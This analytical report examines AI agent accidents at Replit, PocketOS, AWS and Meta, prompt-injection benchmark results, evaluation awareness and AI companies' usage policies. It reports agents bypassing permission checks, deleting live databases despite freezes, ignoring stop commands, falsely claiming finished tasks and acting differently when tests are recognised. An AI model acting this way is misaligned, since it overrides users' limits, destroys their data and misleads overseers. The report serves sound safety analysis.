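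Companies can find rarer failures by watching an agent in actual use. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. In a few cases, the model worked around broken permission checks or started subagents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, so a test with a few hundred runs would almost certainly have missed them. Internal use is a good way to find such problems before the public does, provided that staff don't give the agent access to anything they can't restore.

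### Prompt injection changes with the attacker

The 3/n rule applies only if future cases resemble the tests, but attackers look for cases that the tests missed. In the hardest coding test, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With no injection detectors in place, its success rate was 57%. An earlier version of the attacker, which Gray Swan had trained for less time and on less varied attacks, had a success rate of 9% on the same scenarios. A security team that had seen only the earlier result would have thought the model much safer than it was.

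Anthropic considers the test harsher than real life. Gray Swan's attacker had trained on the test scenarios, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with every attempt. But a real attacker can send the same email to thousands of people. If an attack worked on only 0.1% of the agents that read it, sending it to 1,000 inboxes would compromise one agent on average.

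Comparisons between models have improved since April, when Anthropic complained that there was no standard test. Gray Swan now runs a benchmark developed with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several AI companies. It uses 1,804 attacks that had worked against a range of models in public competitions. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 1% chance of success against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% against the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% against most others. The conditions weren't identical, because Anthropic's classifiers were on and the other companies' public services may or may not have had extra safeguards. The benchmark also compares models rather than the agents built on them, so a buyer choosing between two agents that use Fable 5.1 couldn't tell from it which developer had protected its agent better.

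### What happens when a model recognises a test

Tests are also less informative if a model recognises them and acts differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), examines Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2, the November version of Mythos. Anthropic's automated audit puts the model in simulated situations to check for misconduct. An investigator then uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scores the evidence that recognising the test affected a choice. The score was high in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

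As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this recognition makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model that fails 2% of ordinary tasks but never fails a test it recognises would fail 1.1% of tests if it recognised 43% of them at random, which understates the true rate by nearly half. If it recognised 95%, it would fail only 0.1%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias. Recognition probably isn't random, either. A model may find it easiest to recognise contrived tests of serious misconduct, where a misleading result matters most.

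Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describe AI behaviour that undermines oversight as a major challenge to safety testing in practice, and call for evaluations that remain valid when models recognise tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its assessment the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

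### Who shortened the testing time?

By 2025, OpenAI had reportedly cut the time it allowed for safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the Financial Times reported that April that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

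The evidence for 2026 is less direct. Fable 5.1's training data extends to June 2026 and Anthropic released the model on September 1, so it had at most three months to test the final version, half the time that GPT-4 reportedly got. Anthropic may not have tested less, because it also tested earlier versions throughout the later stages of training, and automated tests can now do in hours what would once have taken people weeks. But outside testers still need time to study a model and investigate surprising results.

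Providers can also release a model quickly by making its safeguards too strict at first. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 with cyber classifiers that it knew would block some harmless requests, and planned to make them more accurate later. The early release therefore meant that some customers would have legitimate work blocked. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It said it would initially limit the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers. So commercial pressure hasn't stopped providers from adding protection before a launch.

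Reports about the 2025 cuts blame rivals more than customers. City AM describes OpenAI as racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, and doesn't mention developers asking for less testing. In 2026, OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. That timing also fits a race between providers, but it could be chance, since both companies must have been preparing for months. Customers still matter indirectly, because the providers are competing largely for them.

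Customer demand probably has more effect on how long downstream developers test. Cursor, GitHub and AWS all offered Fable 5.1 on the day Anthropic released it. GitHub reported strong results from its own tests on long coding tasks, so it evidently had access before the release. It may have tested safety too, but a developer that launches on the first day has no time to study the published system card and check its own harness for the weaknesses described there. A developer that waited could lose users if a competitor already offered the model.

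The pace of releases makes waiting even less attractive. Anthropic released six models in less than six months. It published system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30 and Claude Opus 5 on July 24, followed by Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 in November. A developer that spent all of September testing Fable 5.1 in its own product would have finished after Anthropic had released Opus 5.5, which matched or beat Fable 5.1 on many evaluations.

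## What reports of agent accidents show about the cause

If demand brings agents into use before anyone has tested them properly, some should fail in ways that a test would have caught. Several well-known accidents look like examples, but accidents have many causes, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each. Who gave the agent the access it used? Was its autonomy a default or someone's choice? Would an evaluation available at the time have caught the failure? Is there direct evidence that commercial pressure made anyone hurry?

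### Five reported accidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent on Replit, a platform that also hosted the app and its database. He had declared a code freeze, a ban on changes, but the agent deleted his live database of executive contacts. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him a rollback couldn't undo the deletion, but that he then recovered the data himself. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post quoting the magazine Fast Company, credits Replit with the recovery.

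PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database on April 24, 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, writes that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a login credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup. Railway recovered the missing data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

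The accident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, happened in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system, and it deleted and rebuilt the whole environment, which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Amazon says the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it.

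In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. According to The Information, which saw the incident report, the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours staff had access to company and user data they weren't authorised to view. Meta told the press that nobody had mishandled user data.

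The last case probably didn't involve an agent. On October 14, 2026, unnamed sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted a fully edited season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but knew nothing about AI being involved. TV4's programme director then blamed human error and a failed backup. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) noted that her first comments didn't completely rule out AI. But by October 19, TV4 had investigated and found that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4 ran the investigation itself, but its finding is better evidence than the claims of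 anonymous sources.

| Case | Who granted the access? | Default or choice? | Would an available evaluation have caught it? | Direct evidence of commercial haste? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Replit, whose platform let the agent reach live data | Replit's default; the user had asked for a freeze | Yes, a basic test of what the agent could reach | None |
| PocketOS | Nobody knowingly; the agent found a powerful key | Unclear | A check of the key would have; a test of the agent might not | Crane alleges it, but the link to this accident is weak |
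| AWS | Amazon, through an engineer's overly broad permissions | Someone's choice, by Amazon's account | A review of permissions probably would have | Some, from Amazon's management |
| Meta | Meta, which let the agent post on the forum | Unclear | Perhaps the unapproved post, but not necessarily the bad advice | None |
| Swedish TV season | No agent, according to TV4 | Does not apply | A test of the backup would have | None |

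### How the agents got their access

Reports differ on whether Railway offered narrower keys than the one the PocketOS agent used. Crane writes that his company had created the key to add and remove web domains, and had no idea that it could also delete data. He says all of Railway's keys had the same broad permissions, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower keys did exist. He says this key had the broadest access available, covering the whole account, because the process for creating keys "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". In both accounts, the key could do much more than PocketOS needed.

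The Freedom of the Press Foundation says instead that the developer gave the model access to the live system. If that were true, PocketOS would be a good example of a customer accepting a known risk to get more out of an agent. But neither Crane nor Railway, who were both directly involved, describes it that way. Mallett (2026) makes another error in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, stating that Anthropic operates Cursor. Cursor is a downstream developer's product that was using Anthropic's model in this case. The error makes a failure that involved three vendors look like one provider's decision to release an unsafe agent.

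Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer at AWS had "broader permissions than expected", which it called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". But according to the newspaper, Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the people using them and gave them the same permissions, so the agent also had the engineer's excess permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required for such changes.

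### Did users ask for this much autonomy?

Lemkin and Crane's company clearly wanted agents that could work quickly, but they had also asked for restraint. Lemkin got more autonomy than he asked for. His freeze was an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the software enforced it. Crane's company had written safety rules into its project, and he says Cursor's instructions also forbade destructive commands unless the user requested them. He concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems an agent connects to have to enforce the limits.

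It isn't clear how much freedom PocketOS had chosen to give Cursor. The deletion was a terminal command, and Cursor says those need approval by default. Someone may have turned on auto-approval or clicked through a prompt, or Cursor's controls may have failed. Crane blames the controls, and notes that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict the agent. But he doesn't say which settings his company was using. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

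Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless the user configures it otherwise. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". Both statements can be true, and they suggest that an engineer chose to give up a safeguard, much as many Claude Code users did. They don't show whether the engineer switched the prompts off or approved the deletion without reading it carefully.

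A separate accident at Meta is a clearer example of a user choosing to give an agent autonomy. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who leads safety at Meta's AI division, let an OpenClaw agent work on her email. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the agent deleted messages despite clear instructions not to, and kept going when she told it to stop. Nobody was pressing her to use a free program with known security problems, so evidently people who understand the risks better than most can still find such an agent attractive.

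### What a test could have caught

Simple tests of the systems around the agents would have exposed several of these weaknesses. Railway could have tried to delete a database with a key that a customer had created for changing domains. Replit could have checked whether an agent working on a development version could reach live data. An engineer could run either test in minutes without using a model.

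Testing the agent is harder. When Crane reported the deletion on X, Railway's chief executive replied that it shouldn't have been possible and added, "We have evals for this." But the evaluations Railway describes in its account test the agent built into its dashboard. The agent that deleted the data was Cursor's, and it bypassed the dashboard by calling an older interface directly. Good results for Railway's agent, which holds destructive changes for the user to review, did not show what another company's agent could do with a stray key.

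To catch this failure in advance, Cursor's testers would have had to think of hiding a powerful key in an unrelated file and giving the agent a login problem. They might also have needed many runs, because a short test can easily miss a rare failure.

Kiro's failure shows why success rates can mislead. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is often a sensible way to repair a test system, because nobody is using it. Kiro would have passed an evaluation that checked only whether the fault was gone. To catch the failure, the evaluation would also have had to check whether customers could use the service during the repair.

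Meta could have tested its agent by asking it to analyse forum questions and seeing whether it posted the answers. That might have shown that the agent would post without approval, although The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) notes that the engineer using it may have planned to post the answer anyway. The test wouldn't necessarily have caught the bad advice, which did the damage only because someone followed it. Meta's spokesperson said the accident wouldn't have happened if the engineer who followed the advice had known better or done other checks. This is true, but people use such agents partly to avoid doing those checks. The post also carried a label saying that AI had written it, which didn't prevent the accident.

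### Is there evidence of haste?

The best evidence of pressure comes from Amazon. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says the company's leaders wanted 80% of their developers to use Kiro every week and closely tracked how many did. According to Gizmodo, Amazon also steered employees towards Kiro and away from products such as Claude Code, which some engineers preferred. A target like this may lead people to use an agent for work they would otherwise have done more carefully by hand.

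However, the pressure came from managers, and the engineers resisted at least part of it. Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to show that its own staff relied on it. This fits the explanation that companies selling agents create much of the push themselves. There is also no direct evidence that the target affected the engineer who let Kiro change the live system.

Crane also accuses the industry of connecting agents to live systems faster than it is building the means to make them safe. He notes that Railway promoted its MCP server for coding agents the day before the accident. But the agent didn't use that server. It used an interface that deployment scripts had relied on for years, and it would have found the same key even if Railway had never launched the server.

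Railway's own explanation better supports the idea that demand grew faster than safeguards. Abdelwahab writes that the company built the platform for engineers, but that many customers now arrive through an agent and have a much wider range of experience, so the assumptions behind the interface no longer fit as well. People had started using Railway in a riskier way before the company redesigned it for them. This can happen without a rushed launch, when a company leaves an old product unchanged while its customers change how they use it.

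The companies also made repairs quickly. Two days after Lemkin reported the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a July 20, 2025, post reproduced by NDTV that the company had started to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Within days of the PocketOS accident, Railway had extended its dashboard's 48-hour delay on deletions to those made through its interface. Amazon began requiring a second person to review access to live systems. None of these changes needed a better model, so the companies could have made them before the accidents. That suggests safety had been a lower priority than it should have been, but it doesn't show whether the reason was customer demand, competition or an oversight.

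For the four accidents that did involve agents, there is no direct evidence that a customer's demand made a vendor release something early. Several other incidents in 2026 happened during AI companies' own tests, so they don't show customer pressure either.

### Which failures could a script have caused?

Amazon called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" in its accident and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. One way to check such a claim is to imagine an ordinary script sending the same commands. At AWS, a script with the engineer's permissions could have deleted the environment too. At PocketOS, a script with the same key would have deleted the data just as quickly, and the volume's backups would also have disappeared from view. Crane eventually recovered everything only because Railway kept disaster backups elsewhere. The accident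 with the Swedish season involved no agent, only one human error and a backup that didn't work.

Ordinary automation can do more damage than any of these agents did. In October 2025, two months before the Kiro accident, AWS had a 15-hour outage that disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. Engadget reports that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. So replacing agents with conventional scripts would not have made AWS safe.

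But a script runs only the commands that somebody wrote for it, and nobody would write one that responds to a login problem in a test system by searching unrelated files for a key and deleting a storage volume. The agent worked out this plan itself, and it didn't check whether the live system also used the volume. Similarly, the Replit agent made changes during a freeze, and the Meta agent posted an answer that its user had apparently asked it only to prepare. These were the agents' own failures, and better permissions would have limited the damage without correcting the behaviour.

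Agents also make old weaknesses more dangerous because they do more tasks. Suppose a misplaced key leads to a serious accident once in 10,000 tasks. An engineer who does 20 tasks a day would have one about every two years, or 500 working days. A company whose agents do 1,000 tasks a day would have one about every ten days, even if the agents were as careful as the engineer. A permissions system that was tolerable when only people used it may therefore be inadequate for agents. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it didn't publish figures, and comparing mistakes per task would miss the effect of doing more tasks.

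An agent's own account of its mistake is weak evidence about what went wrong. When Crane asked the Cursor agent to explain the deletion, its reply listed the rules it had broken and included a statement that it had guessed. Crane calls this a confession, and news reports repeated it widely. The reply matched Cursor's published wording, which suggests that the rules were in the agent's instructions. But the model wrote it afterward in response to an accusing question, and such an answer can sound convincing without accurately describing what led to the deletion. The Replit agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, a claim much easier to check than an explanation of an agent's mistake.

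### What a controlled study adds

News reports seldom give an agent's exact permissions or describe what it did when nothing went wrong. Researchers can record both if they run the agents themselves. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to break six OpenClaw agents. Four ran the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and two ran Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS accident. Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine, an email account and access to the messaging service Discord. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions.

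The study describes eleven cases in which things went wrong. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, wasted computing resources in endless loops and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without confirming that the secret was gone. The study also describes attacks that agents resisted, including an attempt to get one to help send emails under a false identity. News reports almost never cover such failed attacks.

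In Shapira and colleagues' study, several agents reported finishing a task when they hadn't, which may be the most useful finding for judging accident reports. Such a failure could go unnoticed for months in a real company, and so never reach a journalist or an incident database. The researchers found these cases because they could compare an agent's report with the state of its machine. They also published the full Discord conversations, so others can check their interpretations.

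The study can't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers were trying to cause trouble and chose to give the agents very broad permissions. Most of the agents' actions also began with a person's request, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even after being told to work independently. The study doesn't examine why companies deploy agents. But it showed, before the PocketOS accident, that two weeks was enough for people to find many ways an agent with a strong model and loose permissions could fail. Anyone who gave a similar agent similar freedom after February 2026 could have known this.

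### Why incident counts don't settle the question

More reports of accidents don't necessarily mean agents are becoming more dangerous. If the number of accidents triples in a year while agents do ten times as many tasks, the accident rate per task has fallen by 70%. Nobody publishes a count of all the tasks agents do, so nobody can calculate the rate. Even an accurate rate would count a harmless mistake the same as a lost database.

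The accidents that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. Lemkin and Crane posted about theirs on X, while the AWS and Meta accidents became known because employees talked to journalists or someone shared internal documents. A company that restores its data may never tell anyone. On the other hand, a mistake attracts more attention if people think an agent made it. A Swedish broadcaster's failed backup would hardly have become international news otherwise, and Landymore observes that blaming AI has become fashionable.

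Many of those describing the accidents also have something to sell or defend. Railway's account of the PocketOS deletion promotes its own agent and its MCP server. Railway says "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" with this server because it offers only predefined tools. Predefined tools limit what an agent can do, but it can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use. Crane had contacted lawyers, so he had a reason to stress the vendors' mistakes. Security companies that count agent accidents often sell protection against them. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame its engineer.

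Repeated reporting can make one accident look like several. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, therefore groups reports of the same event. Its entries for PocketOS, Replit and Meta contain three, five and two reports, so counting reports would give ten accidents instead of three. Stories can also keep spreading after a denial. Prada (2026) gives TV4's explanation in the subheading of *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* but still says in the article that an AI agent deleted the show.

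The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise incidents reported in the news. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports significant data loss, although Railway recovered the data. Another entry, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), describes OpenClaw as Meta's, but Meta had only compared its in-house agent to OpenClaw. A researcher using these summaries to count permanent losses or compare vendors would get wrong answers.

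The AI Incident Database's numbering gives a rough idea of its growth. The Replit deletion is incident 1152 and the PocketOS deletion is incident 1469, so if the numbers have no gaps, editors filed about 300 incidents between the two. But those incidents cover every kind of AI, including deepfakes and chatbots. The numbers also don't follow the order of events. The Meta accident is incident 1471, although it happened more than a month before the PocketOS deletion. An apparent surge in a particular month might therefore only mean that the editors were catching up.

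A better estimate would combine accident reports with usage records, which the companies that run agents already have. Anthropic, for example, has a sample of tool calls that includes some irreversible actions. If it knew how many of those actions customers later regretted, it could estimate how often agents do permanent damage, and whether this happens more often to customers who let agents act without approval.

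## How AI companies' usage policies and release decisions responded

Accident reports rarely include a company's reasons for giving an agent so much freedom, but model providers date their usage policies and often explain the changes. If demand from developers led providers to loosen those rules, complaints or new practices should appear before the looser rules.

### OpenAI's review of each application

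When OpenAI launched its API in June 2020 to sell access to its GPT-3 model, it admitted a limited group of customers and reviewed every application before it went live. Its reviewers asked, among other things, how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI considered open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, "especially susceptible to misuse". Developers could make them safer by keeping a person in the loop, limiting the length of the output or restricting its topics.

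OpenAI enforced these limits. Futurism reported in 2021 that OpenAI had told Jason Rohrer, who let users customise his chatbot freely, to restrict the product or shut it down. One user had modelled a chatbot on his dead fiancée. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps*, more than 300 applications were running by March 2021, while tens of thousands of developers were using the API. Many of those developers were probably experimenting, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't show how many applications OpenAI turned down.

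OpenAI removed the controls in stages. In November 2021 it ended the waitlist for the API but kept the review. OpenAI (2021) said that better safeguards, such as a free content filter and models that followed instructions more closely, had made this possible. It also said that it expected to "continue streamlining the process for developers".

OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) that it had capped the length of outputs because it feared long, misleading political articles, but a pilot study found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI had also stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it hadn't expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products. A reviewer reading a developer's plan is unlikely to catch a use that nobody predicted, but someone monitoring the traffic might.

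On October 25, 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). A developer forum thread, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, quotes the company's notice that monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers".

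In March 2023, OpenAI gave more reasons for ending the review. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* lists this among changes the company made after six months of collecting feedback from API customers, and says that better automated monitoring had "unlocked" it. TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* reports that a spokesperson said OpenAI had approved the overwhelming majority of applications, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said one of the company's biggest focuses was becoming "super friendly to developers".

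This is the clearest documented case of developers' wishes helping to loosen a provider's rules. Competition explains it less well, because OpenAI dropped the review shortly before it launched ChatGPT and months before Anthropic released its first Claude model. But OpenAI's safety reasons may also have been sincere. The high approval rate only weakly supports those reasons, since developers may have abandoned risky ideas they expected OpenAI to refuse. Figures on misuse before and after the change would have been better evidence, but OpenAI didn't include any in its explanation.

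When OpenAI removed its general review in 2022, few developers were asking for permission to run agents, so the change wasn't a response to demand for autonomy. Auto-GPT appeared five months later and didn't have to pass a review. It would have done badly under the 2020 criteria because it accepted any objective and could run without a person in the loop. But the review might not have stopped it, because each user ran Auto-GPT with their own OpenAI account. Developers in the forum thread weren't sure whether OpenAI's rules covered such products.

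### When does a person have to review a decision?

Later policies set fewer conditions for launching an application and focused on which decisions need human supervision. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) prohibited automated decisions in areas that affect people's rights or well-being, such as finance, employment and healthcare. It made no exception for supervised decisions, but the rule's scope was unclear because it appeared in a list of misleading content. Since December 2024, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* has prohibited such decisions only if they materially harm someone's rights and nobody supervises them.

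Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the update introduced no new policies and didn't change enforcement. The new wording appears looser, but if Google had always tolerated supervised decisions, the update clarified the rule without giving customers more freedom.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) already set special requirements for high-risk uses. Its *Usage policy update* (2025), announced that August, added a section on prohibited hacking. The company explained that it had released its own agents and that its models powered many of the leading coding agents. It had offered computer control for ten months by then, so the explicit rules came after the product. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our Usage Policy* separately gave examples of how existing bans, such as the one on surveillance, applied to agents.

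In the same update, Anthropic said that its high-risk requirements, which include human oversight, applied only to consumer-facing model output, not dealings between businesses. It called this a clarification and said business use had expanded, but the change loosened the rule for any company that had read the old version more broadly. Anthropic also relaxed its ban on political content, evidently because users complained that it blocked policy research and civic education.

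In 2026 Anthropic appears to have reversed the exemption for businesses. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of the changes clarify existing rules after a year in which Claude had "taken on longer, more independent work". But the new *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review any high-risk recommendation about an individual before anyone acts on it, including when an employer makes decisions about its own workers. The policy exempts some decisions that are wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim.

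Anthropic also added rules for machines that act without human approval and could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it, and limits such as those on speed and force must work independently of the model. Crane reached a similar conclusion about software after PocketOS lost its database, but Anthropic requires such limits only for physical equipment.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect that October, barred the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The version in force since November 20, 2026, replaces "decisions" with "actions", which include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) calls this a clarification, but the new wording covers more, because an agent can submit a person's application for benefits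 without deciding anything.

| In force | Change | Direction | Before or after the practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | OpenAI ends the API waitlist | Loosened | Before; it let new developers in |
| October–November 2022 | OpenAI ends advance approval and registration | Loosened | Before agents were common |
| December 2024 | Google allows supervised decisions in high-risk areas | Looser wording, but Google says nothing changed | After; lenders and insurers had long automated decisions |
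| September 2025 | Anthropic lists prohibited hacking activities | Mostly clarified | After it released its own agents |
| September 2025 | Anthropic exempts dealings between businesses | Loosened in effect | After business use had grown |
| October 2025 | OpenAI adopts one set of policies for all products | Mostly clarified | After it released its own agents |
| November 2026 | Anthropic requires review of high-risk recommendations about individuals | Tightened | After |
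| November 2026 | Anthropic sets rules for physical machines | Tightened | Probably before such uses became common |
| November 2026 | OpenAI extends its rule from decisions to actions | Tightened in effect | After it released its own agents |

AI companies mostly wrote their agent-specific rules after releasing the agents, as we would expect if practice were changing policy. But the latest revisions are stricter, and if pressure for autonomy worked mainly through usage policies, they would be looser.

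These rules also don't apply to most business agents. Anthropic's rules require a qualified reviewer when an insurer's agent declines to renew a customer's policy, but not when a software company's agent moves a renewal date. Neither company's high-risk rules would clearly have required anyone to approve the deletion of PocketOS's database. Anthropic's decision to make auto-approval the default in Claude Code probably affected ordinary agents' freedom far more than any of these revisions did.

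### Limits on other companies' harnesses

Anthropic has restricted the use of outside harnesses with its subscriptions, but mainly in ways that affect who pays. The restrictions began with weekly usage limits on August 28, 2025. The Hans India's *Anthropic Sets Weekly Limits on Claude AI to Curb Misuse, Maintain Reliability* attributes the limits to people running the coding agent continuously in the background, account sharing, and the need to keep the service reliable.

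On February 18, 2026, soon after OpenClaw's surge, Anthropic revised its consumer terms. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* says the change centred on how people log in to Claude through outside agents. Anthropic's November policy still prohibits unauthorised services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is making them.

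A flat fee works badly for a provider when an agent runs around the clock. Suppose a user on the $200-a-month plan runs a harness that uses $1,000 of tokens a month at API prices. Anthropic receives $800 less than it would from an API customer doing the same work, and has less computing capacity left for everyone else. The user can still run the same harness through the API, with the same access to email and files, by paying per token. Cost and capacity therefore explain the restriction better than safety does.

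Anthropic's own coding agent can run unattended on a subscription, so the limit on outside agents is weak evidence of caution, like Facebook's treatment of Vine. The limit may still have reduced the number of agents running around the clock, since some hobbyists won't pay API prices. Others may have switched to a cheaper model that is easier to attack.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic's treatment of Claude Mythos is much better evidence of restraint. On April 7, 2026, the company revealed that the model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic gave the preview to 11 companies and organisations so they could find and fix vulnerabilities, and didn't sell it to the public, though many developers would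 presumably have paid for it.

About nine weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By September, Fable 5.1 was the same model as Mythos 5.1 but with stricter safeguards. Ordinary customers therefore had most of the capability, while Anthropic kept tighter control over its use for hacking. The delay was short, but it gave defenders a head start and Anthropic time to work on safeguards.

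Anthropic disabled both June models three days after launch, according to Burns in *US export control directive forces Anthropic to disable Fable 5*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* dates the announcement to June 12. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the US government had ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, and the company shut out everyone to make sure it complied. The episode shows that a government can quickly cause a product to be withdrawn despite demand, but the order concerned users' nationality, not how much freedom their agents had.

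Providers have also brought back advance approval for some dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* described models for authorised hacking, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, that customers could use only after separate approval. Anthropic has verification programmes for customers who want looser safeguards for cybersecurity or life-science work. Since November, OpenAI has also required approval for companies that give others direct access to its models, but not for those that only build products on them. A developer whose agent can delete customer records still doesn't need such approval.

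The difference probably exists because providers see cyberattacks as a worse danger than agent mistakes such as deleting a database. They can trace a model's ability to write a novel cyberattack to their own training, and one attack could harm thousands of strangers. A deleted database usually harms one customer, and the provider can argue that the customer gave the agent the access it needed to delete it.

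### Promises that depend on competitors

Some of the providers' broader safety commitments depend explicitly on what their rivals do. As described earlier, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay models that could pose catastrophic risks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new condition, under which Anthropic would delay such models "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

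In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. The signers said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

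These statements attribute the pressure to rivals, and they concern how quickly companies build more powerful models. They don't mention developers who want fewer approval prompts. Anthropic's condition covers developing a model as well as releasing it, and a provider would have reasons to race even if it had no customers. Axios reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June, so a stronger model helps the company build the next one whether or not it sells access. Governments add to the pressure. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

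Blaming competitors also conveniently makes a company's own speed look unavoidable. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Those rules could have applied to its competitors too.

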